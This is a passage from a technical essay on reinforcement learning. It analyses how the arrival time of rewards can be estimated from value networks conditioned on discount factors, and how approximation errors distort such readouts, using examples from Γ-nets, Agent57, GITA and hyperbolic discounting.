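One figure goes further, showing samples for a single task in the giant maze at γ = 0.99, 0.995 and 0.998. The last of these has a timescale of 500 steps, twice the longest in training if the model used the listed settings. At γ = 0.99, samples from the models with and without the consistency loss look similar. At 0.998, the model without the loss misses the most distant part of the true distribution, while the model with it captures that part and puts fewer samples on the wrong side of walls.

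This suggests that training horizons to agree also helps beyond the trained range, but the evidence is a visual comparison on one task, with no error measurements at that discount. The loss only pairs discounts up to 0.996, so it doesn't directly correct the output at 0.998. Chaining would be a safer way to reach 0.998, since it takes an average of five links at γ = 0.99 and doesn't query the model outside its trained range.

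### Planning with chained predictions

The planner in the same paper relies on chains of this kind. It extends the method of Janner and colleagues so that each link can have its own policy and discount, and it uses the resulting scores to choose between sequences of policies. With the hierarchical policy, planning raised the success rate in the giant maze from 42% to 79%, so the chained predictions were accurate enough to improve the agent's choices.

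The consistency loss contributed little to this, improving success rates by a relative average of only 5%. Farebrother and colleagues estimate that the links are 50 to 100 steps long, and they attribute the small gain to ordinary training already being accurate enough at that length to rank the options. Planning success is therefore a poor test of whether the longest predictions are right.

It is also a poor test of the values. The mazes used a planning discount of 0.999, a timescale of 1,000 steps, but for most policy types the chain had five links with timescales of 50, 50, 100, 100 and 200 steps. Under the chaining weights, 58% of the total weight falls beyond the last link. A planner that ignores this remainder can still pick the best plan, but for a steady reward it would estimate less than half the true value at γ = 0.999.

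## Does every discount describe the same future behaviour?

The world model that Farebrother and colleagues used for planning takes the policy and the discount as separate inputs, so a user can hold the behaviour fixed and change only the horizon. In many other agents, a single input sets both, so changing γ changes what the agent does as well as how much later rewards count. Values at two discounts can therefore describe different future behaviour.

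Whether this happens depends on the training target. The usual bootstrapping target, r + γV(s′, γ), evaluates one fixed policy if the transitions follow that policy. To learn the best policy for each discount, the learner instead uses

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′, γ)

where Q(s, a, γ) is the value of taking action a and then acting as well as possible, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ at the next state. The best action can differ from one γ to the next. Either target can train the same architecture, so a network's inputs and outputs don't show which kind of value it has learned.

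### A choice that flips with the discount

Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 at delay 2 and a reward of 3 at delay 12. The options are worth γ^2 and 3γ^12, which are equal when γ^10 = 1/3. This gives γ ≈ 0.896, a timescale of 9.6 steps. The agent does better to take the smaller reward if γ is below this value and to wait for the larger one if γ is above it.

| Discount γ | Value of taking the 1 | Value of waiting for the 3 | Best value | Delay of the best option |
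|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 2 |
| 0.896 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2 or 12 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 12 |

The best value follows γ² up to the switch and 3γ^12 after it. The curve is continuous but has a kink at the switch, where its slope rises abruptly from 1.8 to 10.8. No fixed policy with bounded rewards can have a value curve with a kink.

Applying the two-discount formula to the best values at 0.85 and 0.95 gives a delay of 7.3 steps, but neither choice produces a reward at that time. The values are exact, so the error comes from the formula's false assumption that both values discount the same sequence of rewards, not from the network. The result also depends heavily on the discounts used. Discounts of 0.8 and 0.9 give 2.4 steps, while 0.89 and 0.95 give 11.0.

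A fixed policy can also produce an in-between delay, so such a delay isn't a warning sign in itself. For an agent that always tosses a coin between the two options, the values at discounts of 0.85 and 0.95 give a delay of 7.1 steps. That is a legitimate average over rewards that one agent can expect, whereas the 7.3 averages over two agents, one of which takes the small reward while the other waits.

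The shape rules for non-negative rewards also can't distinguish the value of a fixed policy from the best value at each γ. A fixed policy's value never falls as γ rises, is convex in γ, and has a logarithm that is convex in log γ. The best value is the maximum of such curves, and taking a maximum preserves all three properties. A network can therefore satisfy all three rules even if its values at different discounts describe different future behaviour.

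Evaluating the same choice at both discounts solves the problem. Waiting is worth 0.43 at γ = 0.85 and 1.62 at γ = 0.95, and these values give exactly 12 steps. But a network trained only on best values has no output for the 0.43, because waiting isn't the best choice at 0.85. (A network that also takes the action as an input would have one here, but only because the agent makes a single choice.)

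### When do the best policies agree?

A readout from best values is sound if the best policies for both discounts take the same actions in every state the agent can reach from the current one. Agreement on the next action isn't enough. If the choice between the 1 and the 3 came at the end of a corridor, both policies would take the same actions along the corridor, but a readout from its first tile would still mix the two futures.

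With a single goal and no randomness, the shortest route is best at every discount above 0, so all these discounts describe the same behaviour. With randomness, the best route can depend on the discount even when there is only one goal. Naderian and colleagues tested their step-count method on a frozen lake, a small grid with holes where the agent slips sideways on a fifth of its moves. When allowed 6 steps, the minimum needed to reach the goal, the agent took the direct route past the holes. When allowed 24, it went around them, although not every training run found this safer route.

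Low discount factors favour speed and high ones favour safety. For example, if a direct route takes 6 steps and succeeds 70% of the time, and a detour takes 14 steps and always succeeds, the direct route is better when γ is below about 0.956 and the detour is better when it is above.

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the best policy stops changing once the discount is close enough to 1, because the values of any two policies, plotted against the discount, cross only finitely many times. A policy that is optimal at every discount from that point up to 1 is called Blackwell optimal. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, in tasks of limited length where the only reward is for success at the end, such policies have the highest possible chance of success and, among the policies that achieve it, the shortest paths.

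All discounts above the last switch therefore describe the same behaviour, but that switch can be very close to 1. If the later reward in the example were 1.01 instead of 3, the best choice would switch at γ ≈ 0.999, which corresponds to a timescale of about 1,000 steps.

### Which policy does each network evaluate?

Several agents besides Γ-nets and the meta-gradient agent take some form of horizon as an input. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari test. The agent learns 32 policies, each with its own discount. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor, MEME, that keeps this family of policies.

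*Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues, 2026) presents GITA, a method whose value network takes a number k instead of a discount. GITA treats k steps of recorded experience as one transition and discounts once per transition, so a larger k means a longer horizon.

Naderian and colleagues defined the D-function, the discount-conditioned alternative to their step-count method, as the expected value of γ^(T−1), where T is the number of steps the agent takes to reach the goal.

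| Design | Horizon input | Policy behind the training target | Can behaviour change with the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-nets | γ and τ | One trained agent, held fixed | No |
| Meta-gradient agent | γ | The policy network's behaviour at that γ | Yes |
| Agent57 | Index of a policy | Best actions for that policy's discount and reward | Yes, and so can the reward |
| MEME | None (separate heads) | As in Agent57 | Yes, and so can the reward |
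| GITA | k | Close to the best continuation in the data at that k | Yes |
| D-functions | γ | Best actions at that γ | Yes |

Only Γ-nets guarantee that every discount describes the same behaviour, because Sherstan and colleagues kept the agent fixed and used no maximum over actions in the target.

In the meta-gradient agent of Xu and colleagues, both the value and policy networks receive γ as an input, so the value at γ = 0.95 is an estimate for the policy given that γ. After the agent changes γ, training no longer corrects the value at the old setting, but updates at the new setting still change the shared weights. Comparing values across discounts can therefore mix different stages of learning and different policies.

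In Agent57, the rewards differ too. Each policy adds a novelty bonus to the game's reward, and policies that weight the bonus more heavily have shorter horizons. The discounts range from 0.99 to 0.9999, which correspond to horizons of 100 to 10,000 steps. Separate networks estimate the game reward and the bonus, but both evaluate the policy that is best for the combined reward. Using only the game-reward network therefore removes the difference in rewards, but the policies being evaluated still behave differently.

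Badia and colleagues used a small test that shows how large this difference can be. An agent and a coin start at random places in an empty 15 by 15 room, and touching the coin earns 1 and ends the episode. The best policy walks straight to the coin when there is no bonus, but with a large bonus it avoids the coin and visits the other squares, so its game reward is 0. A timing readout that compared the two game-reward values would have to divide by zero or take the logarithm of zero.

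They also tested a simpler agent with no bonus that varied only the discount. All its values refer to the same reward, but each still reflects the best policy for its own discount. In both agents, the training targets compress large values with a function close to √(z + 1) − 1 for positive z, which turns 50 and 100 into about 6.1 and 9.0. Computing a readout requires undoing this compression first, because the compressed numbers in this example would make the delay 44% too short.

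MEME trains all its policies on every recorded trajectory, whichever policy collected it. But each head's target follows that head's own policy, so their values can still describe different futures. Γ-nets, by contrast, share both the data and the target policy across discounts.

The answer is less obvious for GITA, because it has a single policy for choosing subgoals and that policy doesn't receive k. However, the values don't estimate that policy's returns, because the loss penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Suppose two continuations are equally common in the data and lead to targets of 0 and 1. If the loss weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, the estimate settles at 0.9 instead of the average, 0.5. The value at each k therefore leans towards the best continuation at that scale, which may not be the one the agent will follow.

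### Why D-functions need finer accuracy

D-functions are designed so that behaviour changes with γ. Naderian and colleagues proposed them as a way to choose between speed and reliability after training.

Their drawback is that they require high accuracy. As in the earlier five-step example, a two-step detour at γ = 0.99 lowers the value by only about 2%, so the network must keep each error below half that gap, or about 1% of the value, to guarantee that the direct action ranks first. If the network instead predicts the chance of arriving within h steps, with h set to the length of the shortest route, the gap is 1 and errors below 0.5 preserve the ranking.

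Lowering the discount widens the gap for nearby goals but shrinks it for distant ones. The table gives γ^d − γ^(d+2), the cost of a two-step detour on the way to a goal d steps away:

| Distance d (steps) | Gap at γ = 0.9 | Gap at γ = 0.99 | Largest gap at any γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.112 | 0.019 | 0.123 (at γ = 0.85) |
| 20 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.035 (at γ = 0.95) |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.007 | 0.007 (at γ = 0.99) |

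The best discount for ranking actions has a timescale close to the distance. Even there, the gap at 100 steps is less than 0.01.

Experiments by Dutenhefner and colleagues support this pattern. They trained a separate value network for each k and measured how well differences in value ranked subgoals by real progress towards the goal. Networks with small k ranked subgoals best when the goal was near, and the best k grew with distance in every environment. In a maze with a rolling ball, the rank correlation for k = 1 fell to about zero as the goal moved away, while k = 8 still had a correlation of about 0.5 at twice that distance.

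The step-count method has its own weakness, because its gap of 1 depends on choosing h well. If h is two steps longer than the shortest route, the detour also arrives in time and both actions have a value of 1. Naderian and colleagues chose the shortest horizon at which the chance of success reached a set share of its maximum (90% on the frozen lake).

The narrow gaps in D-functions also complicate a timing readout. If the network's errors reverse the ranking of the two routes at γ = 0.99, the agent takes the detour. The true best value at that discount is then the value of a route the agent won't take, and the network's estimate may not match the value of either route.

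### When the input omits the time left

Even at a single discount, the same input can lead to different future behaviour. In *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) studied agents in which a high-level policy sets a subgoal every H steps and a low-level policy pursues it until the next one. The value of a subgoal depends on how many steps remain before the high-level policy chooses again.

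Suppose two situations differ only in this remaining time and have true values A and B. If the network's input omits the time, it must output the same number q for both. The two errors add up to at least the difference between A and B, so at least one of them is half that difference or more. Setting q to the midpoint makes both errors exactly half the difference, and neither more training nor a larger network can reduce the larger error below that.

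Liu and Jing illustrate this with a one-state world. The current subgoal earns 1 per step until the high-level policy switches to a subgoal that earns nothing. They apply the discount only at the switch, so the steps before it count in full. The value is 1 with one step left before the switch and 2 with two steps left. The best single estimate for both cases is 1.5, which is off by 0.5 in each.

Supplying γ doesn't help, because both situations have the same γ. With ordinary discounting at every step, the unavoidable error can also grow with the horizon. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until control changes hands and nothing afterwards, with either 10 or 100 steps left:

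| Steps left | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Timing readout (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 63.4 | 19.4 |
| Unknown (midpoint of the values) | 8.3 | 36.5 | 15.6 |

The smallest possible worst-case error is 1.7 at γ = 0.9 but 26.9 at γ = 0.99. A network trained on complete returns, with both situations equally common, would learn the midpoints. It would give a delay of 15.6 steps in both cases, which is nearly four times the true delay when control is about to switch.

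The time left also matters when an episode has a fixed length. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues pointed out in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that standard robot-control benchmarks stop after a set number of steps, yet most value networks ignored this. Their alternative predicts an average reward per step, multiplies it by the discounted number of steps left, and adds a correction for the current state. Agents with this value function scored higher than the versions they were compared with, but the scores don't measure how much more accurate the value estimates were.

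Liu and Jing's full method, which takes the remaining time into account, succeeded in 32.8% of attempts to get a simulated four-legged robot across a gap, compared with 9.6% for an older method. The two methods differ in several other ways, and every variant in the paper's main ablations keeps the remaining time, so these results don't show how much including it helps. An agent can use the elapsed time instead if the schedule is known.

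## How do errors in value become errors in timing?

If the values at every discount describe the same behaviour and a single reward is due, exact values would give an exact arrival time. A trained network's values always contain some error, and the resulting timing error depends mostly on how much the value error differs between discounts.

### The error of a two-discount readout

Let γ₁ be the smaller discount and γ₂ the larger. Suppose the network's values are too high by fractions e₁ and e₂, so that e₁ = 0.02 means 2% too high. The two-discount formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of the values, which turns these factors into separate terms:

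estimated delay = true delay + [log(1 + e₂) − log(1 + e₁)] / log(γ₂/γ₁)

For small errors, log(1 + e) is close to e, so

timing error ≈ (e₂ − e₁) / log(γ₂/γ₁)

If both values are 10% too high, the error cancels and the readout is still exact. If only the value at the larger discount is too high, the reward seems to be further away than it is. The table shows the cost of a 2% difference between the two relative errors:

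| Discounts | Timescales (steps) | Timing error (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.99 | 10 and 100 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 10 and 20 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 and 0.96 | 20 and 25 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 and 0.999 | 100 and 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 and 0.995 | 100 and 200 | 4.0 |

Pairs of close timescales give inaccurate timing because their true values are nearly equal, so even a small error is large relative to the difference between them. Pairs of long timescales give inaccurate timing even when they are far apart. Since log(γ₂/γ₁) is roughly 1/τ₁ − 1/τ₂, raising the upper timescale τ₂ can't reduce the timing error much below the relative difference times the lower timescale τ₁. This limit is 2 steps when τ₁ = 100.

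The two errors may be correlated. If each has a standard deviation of 2% and they are independent, the timing error for discounts 0.95 and 0.96 has a standard deviation of 2.7 steps. With a correlation of 0.9, it drops to 0.9 steps. A conditioned network uses the same weights at both discounts, so its errors at neighbouring discounts are probably more correlated than those of two separately trained networks. The Γ-net experiments can't confirm this because they report the size of the error at each timescale but don't compare the errors at two timescales in the same state.

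### When the value is small

A 2% error is an optimistic assumption for small values, because training on squared error does little to make a network predict a value of 0.005 to within 2%.

Suppose instead that each value can be off by 0.01, whatever its size, and that a reward of 1 is due at delay 20. The upper discount is 0.99. The last column shows how late the readout is when the upper value is 0.01 too high and the lower value is 0.01 too low.

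| Lower discount | True value there | Timing error (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.012 | 9.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.122 | 1.0 |
| 0.93 | 0.234 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.358 | 1.0 |
| 0.98 | 0.668 | 2.7 |

With a lower discount of 0.80, the value is barely larger than the error, and with 0.98, the two discounts are too close together. The best lower discount here has a timescale of about 14 steps, somewhat shorter than the delay, but anything from 0.90 to 0.95 works nearly as well.

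The same pair, γ = 0.90 and 0.99, can fail badly for a more distant reward. At delay 50, the value at γ = 0.90 is only 0.005. If the network's output there is 0.01 too high, the readout is 39 steps instead of 50. If it is 0.01 too low, the output is negative and has no logarithm, so there is no readout.

The best pair of discounts therefore depends on the delay, which the user is trying to estimate. One remedy is to make a rough estimate first and use it to choose a better pair. This is easy with a conditioned network, because it has an output at every discount.

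### The price of wide spacing

These are all reasons to spread the two discounts apart, as long as neither value gets too small. With several rewards, however, widely spaced discounts make the rewards harder to distinguish.

In the first corridor, which has a coin and a later prize, the discount pair 0.90 and 0.99 gives 19.6 steps, an average of slope-based readouts that range from 6.9 to 39.2 between those discounts. The pair 0.95 and 0.96 gives 22.4 steps, and its readouts range only from 19.9 to 24.9. The close pair therefore describes the rewards at one timescale fairly precisely, but a 2% difference in error between its two values shifts its result nine times as far as it would shift the wide pair's.

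A single wide pair also can't show that there are two rewards, because one reward of a suitable size at delay 19.6 would produce exactly the same two values.

A third discount can distinguish a single reward from rewards spread out in time. In the corridor, the estimated delay is 11.7 steps using discounts of 0.90 and 0.95, and 29.9 steps using 0.95 and 0.99. A single reward would give the same delay for both pairs, so the corridor's rewards must be spread out. Dividing the increase in delay by the distance between the midpoints of the two pairs, measured in log γ, gives an estimate of the delay's variance. For the corridor, the standard deviation is about 20 steps.

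The estimate of spread subtracts twice, first between values and then between readouts, so errors in value affect it more than they affect the estimate of delay. Suppose there is only one reward, its arrival time is certain, and the middle value is 2% too low. The lower readout falls by 0.4 steps and the upper one rises by 0.5, so the arrival time appears to have a spread of about 4 steps.

### Accurate values, inaccurate slopes

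Suppose the values for the earlier example, a reward of 1 at delay 20, are exact at γ = 0.90 (0.122) and γ = 0.95 (0.358). Linear interpolation in γ between them gives 0.280 at γ = 0.9333, a timescale of 15 steps. The true value is 0.252, so the estimate is 11% too high.

An 11% error in value is tolerable for many purposes, but the timing readouts are much less accurate. Comparing the values at γ = 0.90 and γ = 0.9333 gives 22.9 steps, and comparing those at γ = 0.9333 and γ = 0.95 gives 14.1. The readouts also fall as γ rises, which can't happen with true values when no reward is negative.

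The table compares this with two other ways to fill the gap. "Lower" is the readout from 0.90 and 0.9333, and "upper" is the readout from 0.9333 and 0.95.

| Interpolation | Value at 0.9333 | Value error | Lower (steps) | Upper (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight in γ | 0.280 | +11% | 22.9 | 14.1 |
| Straight in τ | 0.240 | −5% | 18.7 | 22.7 |
| log V straight in log γ | 0.252 | 0% | 20.0 | 20.0 |

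The last rule is exact only because there is a single reward. With several rewards, it keeps the readout constant between the two known discounts, which at least avoids a false drop in it. This is probably the better way to interpolate when reading times from separate heads, even if a straight line gives similar accuracy for the values.

In all three cases the outer pair, 0.90 and 0.95, still gives exactly 20 steps. The errors appear between these two discounts, where the straight line starts on the true curve, rises above it and then returns to it. Its slope is therefore too steep at first and too shallow later, which causes errors in the readout because the readout depends on the slope.

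Adding training discounts reduces the value error faster than the timing error. Suppose the network is also exact at γ = 0.925, so the gap up to 0.95 is half as wide. Two thirds of the way across it, the value error is 2.8%, about a quarter of what it was. The two readouts are 21.6 and 16.8 steps, so their errors have only halved. This is usual for straight-line interpolation, because the error in the value shrinks with the square of the spacing, while the error in the slope shrinks only in proportion to it.

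This problem is inherent in a ReLU network whose only timescale input is γ, because its output for any given state is piecewise linear in γ. If one linear piece covered the gap from 0.90 to 0.95, the readout computed from its slope would fall from 35 steps at γ = 0.90 to 13 at γ = 0.95. Shorter pieces would produce smaller falls, with an upward jump at each join. The readout can therefore zigzag even when the values look smooth on a plot. A second timescale input, such as the τ/100 that Γ-nets receive, makes the pieces curved but doesn't ensure that their slopes are right.

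### Averages are more forgiving

Some uses of multiple discounts add the values together instead of comparing them. The best-known example is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay t has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. People and animals often seem to discount this way. The weight falls by a larger fraction per step at short delays than at long ones, so no single γ can reproduce it.

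Averaging many exponential discounts can produce hyperbolic discounting. If γ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γ^t is exactly 1/(1 + t). Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, used this fact to build an agent out of many small learners, each with its own discount and a vote on the next action. They gave the agent a choice between two levers with different rewards and adjusted the delay on one lever until the agent chose both equally often. The resulting delays fitted hyperbolic discounting, although every learner discounted exponentially. Dozens of learners gave a close match. Fewer learners made the output noisier, but the results were qualitatively the same with as few as 10.

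Fedus and colleagues brought the idea to deep networks with separate heads. They write the hyperbolic value as a weighted sum of ordinary values,

V_hyp = ∫ w(γ)·V(γ) dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k)·γ^(1/k − 1)

and approximate the integral with a finite list of discounts. Other weights w(γ) give other discount functions. They interpret the weights as a belief about risk. A known chance of dying at each step leads to ordinary discounting, as the breakdown-prone robot showed earlier, whereas a particular kind of uncertainty about that chance leads to hyperbolic discounting.

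One test of this used Pathworld, where an agent makes one choice among several paths. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end. Each episode has a hidden risk of death per step, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05. Path 4 is therefore worth 4/(1 + 0.05 × 16), or about 2.2, and path 10 is worth about 1.7.

With the correct k of 0.05, the weighted sum had a mean squared error of 0.002 across the paths, while the single discounts tested had errors between 0.566 and 2.809. But the weights have to suit the environment. Doubling k to 0.1 raised the error to 0.493, and halving it raised the error to 0.814. When the hidden risk came from a uniform distribution with the same average, the weighted sum had an error of 0.235, only slightly lower than the 0.266 for a single discount of 0.975.

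The first of these results shows that a finite sum can replace the integral. The others measure the loss caused by a wrong belief about risk. Neither these results nor the Atari results measure how inaccurate values affect the sum. Fedus and colleagues found that an agent acting on hyperbolic values beat the standard agent on 14 of 19 Atari games, but an agent that learned the same values and acted on only one discount did nearly as well. They attribute the gain to learning over several horizons at once.

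The hyperbolic sum tolerates small errors in value because its weights are all positive and add up to 1. If no value is off by more than 0.01, the sum can't be off by more than 0.01, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The timing readout also uses fixed weights, but it applies them to the logarithms of values, and for the discounts 0.95 and 0.96 they are about +95 and −95. These weights cancel any error the two logarithms share, but multiply any difference between their errors by about 95.

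In the delay-20 example, the plain average of the values at discounts 0.90, 0.9333 and 0.95 is 0.244. The 11% error in the middle value raises this average by less than 4%, but it put the upper timing readout off by 30%. If every value is instead 10% too high, the average is also 10% too high, but the timing readout is unaffected.

Another drawback of averaging is that an average still mixes up reward size and delay. At k = 0.05, a reward of 1 at delay 20 and a reward of 2 at delay 60 both have a hyperbolic value of 0.5, so telling them apart requires some comparison.

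The other is that the average needs values at very long timescales. Fedus and colleagues capped the largest discount at a level known to be stable and accepted some approximation error. This error can be large for distant rewards. With k = 0.05, a reward of 1 at delay 300 has a hyperbolic value of 0.0625, but discounts up to 0.99 contribute only 0.0025 to that value. The tolerance applies only to errors in the values that go into the average, so it doesn't help with values the network hasn't learned.

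### Learning the delay directly

An agent can also avoid the subtraction by learning a time in the first place. Reinke (2020), in *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each discount its own value table and its own policy, plus a separate estimate T of the number of steps until the episode ends. After a step from s to s′, the update is

T(s) ← T(s) + α·(1 + T(s′) − T(s))

where α is the learning rate. This is bootstrapping with a reward of 1 per step and no discounting. An error in the values affects T only if it changes the agent's actions.

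Reinke used these estimates to choose among the policies when the time limit changed. In a small grid world with seven possible end points, the trained agent adapted to new limits immediately, while ordinary Q-learning (which learns one best policy at a time) needed about 3,000 episodes for each new limit. Reinke measured how well the agent met its objectives, but didn't compare T with the true number of steps.

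T is narrower than a timing readout because it measures the time until the episode ends, which is the time until the reward only if the reward comes at the end. In the first corridor, T would give the correct number of steps to the prize but not the number to the coin. It also requires episodes that end.

A discounted version would cover both rewards. Let M(s) be the sum of each expected reward times its delay and its discount weight, Σ t·γ^t·rₜ. Moving one step closer reduces every delay by 1, so M obeys its own Bellman equation:

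M(s) = γ·[V(s′) + M(s′)], averaged over next states

The slope-based readout divides M(s) by V(s), both at the same γ. A 2% difference between their relative errors changes the estimated delay by 2%, or 0.4 steps at delay 20. That is twice the error for the pair 0.90 and 0.99, but the slope-based readout uses only one timescale. These figures come from a derivation, and the errors in M could be larger than those in V because M's targets include the network's estimates of both M and V.

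### A trained decoder

The methods so far use fixed formulas. In their simulations, Masset and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to work out the arrival time from the values.

In principle, a fixed linear formula can convert values at many discounts into the expected reward at every delay. In practice, small errors in value can become large errors in timing, because different reward schedules can have almost identical values. For example, the value of a reward of 1 at delay 10 differs from that of two rewards of 0.5 at delays 9 and 11 by only 0.6% at γ = 0.9 and 0.005% at γ = 0.99. Any formula that separates these schedules must magnify the differences, and it also magnifies any errors in the values. Masset and colleagues note that the linear decoder is very sensitive to noise. When they used one to decode reward delays from the activity of dopamine neurons in mice, they added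 a penalty that favoured small, stable solutions.

The main simulation used the 15-state track described earlier, with reward sizes from 1 to 10. The decoder had a single hidden layer of 32 units and chose one of the 15 possible times. It trained over 2,000 episodes, and the only feedback it received was whether each answer was right or wrong.

The researchers compared one, two and three discounts. With one discount, many combinations of reward size and time have almost the same value, but a precise decoder might still memorise the tiny differences. To prevent this, they varied the learning rate slightly and ran between 59 and 99 rounds of updates. Three discounts (0.6, 0.9 and 0.99) were enough for a single reward, but with two rewards on the track, five gave more accurate answers.

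### Reading the time before learning has finished

Masset and colleagues also found that the decoder could give the reward's arrival time before the values had converged. A low value under a single discount might mean a distant reward or too little training, but the pattern of values across several discounts can distinguish the two.

A small example shows how. Suppose a corridor has a reward of 1 at delay 5, all values start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. Each walk passes some of the reward's value back by one tile. After 50 walks, the first tile's value has reached 38% of its final level at every discount:

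| Discount | Final value | Value after 50 walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.227 |
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.365 |

The two-discount formula gives 5 steps because the factor of 38% cancels. An agent with only the γ = 0.9 value of 0.227 would infer a delay of 14 steps, even if it knew the size of the reward.

Masset and colleagues prove a more general version for positive rewards that always arrive at the same times. Partial learning multiplies each reward's contribution by a factor that depends on the learning rate, the number of experiences and past rewards, but not on γ. The result assumes that the value estimates for all discounts start out similar and are updated in the same way.

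Small departures from that assumption can cause large timing errors. If the learning rate in the example is 0.08 at γ = 0.99 and still 0.1 at γ = 0.9, the value at 0.99 after 50 walks is 0.198, which is below the value at 0.9, so the readout is −1.4 steps. The error shrinks as both values converge, but in a large environment some states may always be far from convergence.

A shared network could easily violate the assumption. Its initial weights are random, so its first outputs differ across discounts. In a Γ-net with loss scaling, a raw output of 0.001 corresponds to a value of 0.01 at γ = 0.9 and 0.1 at γ = 0.99. If every tile in the example started from those values and then learned at the same rate, the readout after 50 walks would be 6.4 steps. Learning speeds can also differ across discounts, because Γ-nets train more often at τ = 100 than at any one middle timescale and an update at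 one discount can speed up or slow down learning at another.

In one test, Masset and colleagues partly shared values across discounts by replacing 10% of the next state's value in each update with the average over all the discounts. The decoder still identified the right time in 82% of episodes, against about 7% for guessing, and in 92% of episodes in the version with incomplete learning. This sharing permanently distorts the values. After the update rule has been applied until the values settle, the two-discount formula with discounts 0.9 and 0.99 gives an estimated delay of about 7 steps for a reward 10 steps away, and about 4 for a reward 5 steps away.

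The decoder can correct this distortion because it is regular. If a reading of 7 always corresponds to a delay of 10, a decoder can learn the correction from enough examples. The same applies to the straight-line interpolation between 0.90 and 0.95. For rewards at delays of 10, 20 and 30 steps, its lower readouts are 10.7, 22.9 and 36.0 steps. Each is wrong, but no two delays share a reading, so a decoder could convert the readings back to the true delays.

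In the test with shared values, the decoder was right 94% of the time when it reported the cue's hyperbolic value instead of the arrival time. This fits the argument that averages are easier to decode than differences, but the two tasks used different ranges of rewards and delays, so the gap between 94% and 82% may have other causes.

A decoder can't remove errors that vary unpredictably from state to state. It also needs training examples with known arrival times, and the errors in those examples must follow the same pattern as the errors it will correct. The simulations drew training and test episodes from the same short track and used tables throughout. In a conditioned network, the errors can change with further training or when the network is queried at a discount the decoder wasn't trained on. A correction learned earlier could then make the time estimate less accurate.

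## How can a real expectation be told from an approximation error?

Suppose a robot has learned to walk a corridor with a single prize 50 steps away, and someone then moves the prize to 80 steps away, out of the robot's sight. A timing readout of 50 steps is now wrong, but it still matches what the network learned. The readout may also have no effect on the robot's behaviour, because many agents choose actions with a separate policy network and use values only during training. Deleting the value network after training would not change what those agents do.

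A readout can therefore match any of three things:

- the future that actually follows under the policy
- the prediction the network has learned
- the information that drives the agent's choices

An approximation error matches any of them only by luck. Each match needs its own evidence, since there can be strong evidence for one and none for another.

### Does an output at an untrained discount count?

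Suppose an agent's value network is trained on timescales up to 100 steps, except those between 20 and 50, and the agent always acts on its values at γ = 0.99. The network still gives an output at τ = 30. Does the agent expect what that output implies?

One argument for treating the network's output at an untrained horizon as a real expectation is that people have expectations about questions nobody has asked them. A commuter who knows the timetable expects a train before noon without having thought about noon. Exact values over a range of discounts likewise determine the expected reward at every delay, and Masset and colleagues write that an agent learning at several timescales "implicitly encodes" this sequence of expected rewards. On this view, a query at τ = 30 only makes explicit what the agent has already learned.

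The argument against treating the network's output at an untrained discount as a real expectation is that it may differ from what someone could work out from the trained values. In the earlier constructed case, the cubic term left every trained value exactly right but made the value at γ = 0.95 badly wrong. No update or action depended on that value, so nothing would have corrected it. Anyone who counts that value as an expectation also needs a reason to exclude the number the same network outputs at γ = 1.5.

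This dispute is partly about the word "expectation" and partly empirical. If separately trained copies agree at τ = 30, and their output changes by the right amount when the reward moves, then training has determined that output, and it can fairly be called a learned prediction. It is an expectation the agent acts on only if changing it also changes what the agent does. Beyond the longest trained horizon, the choice of input alone can change the output severalfold, so it seems right to presume an artefact until tests show otherwise.

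### Shape checks

The test that takes the least compute uses only a few queries per state to check whether the network's estimates have properties that the true value must have. When no reward is negative, the true value V never falls as the discount factor γ rises, V is convex in γ, and log V is convex in log γ.

A violation proves that at least one of the values is wrong, and its size gives a minimum for the error. In the delay-20 example, straight-line interpolation gave 0.280 at γ = 0.9333, where the log rule allows at most 0.252 given the two neighbouring values. Even if the error is spread as evenly as possible across the three values, at least one of them is off by about 5%.

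Satisfying all three rules is weak evidence that a network's output is a real expectation. A network that outputs γ^40 for a reward of 1 at delay 20 satisfies them, even though it places the reward 20 steps too late. So does a network that outputs the same plausible curve in every state. Comparing neighbouring states detects the second error, because the delay readout should fall by one step per tile as the robot approaches a single reward, but it doesn't detect the first if the readout is 20 steps too late in every state.

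### The Bellman residual at a held-out discount

The next test needs recorded transitions but no true values. The experimenter picks a held-out discount and averages the temporal-difference errors at that discount over the transitions from each state. Training never pushed this average towards zero, so a small average is more informative here than at a trained discount.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves that the value error in a state equals τ times the discount-weighted average residual over the states the agent goes on to visit. A constant residual e therefore gives a value error of eτ. Even a constant residual of 0.01 gives an error of 1 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.999.

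Residuals of alternating sign largely cancel, so the size of the residual is weak evidence of the size of the value error. At γ = 0.99, an average absolute residual of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

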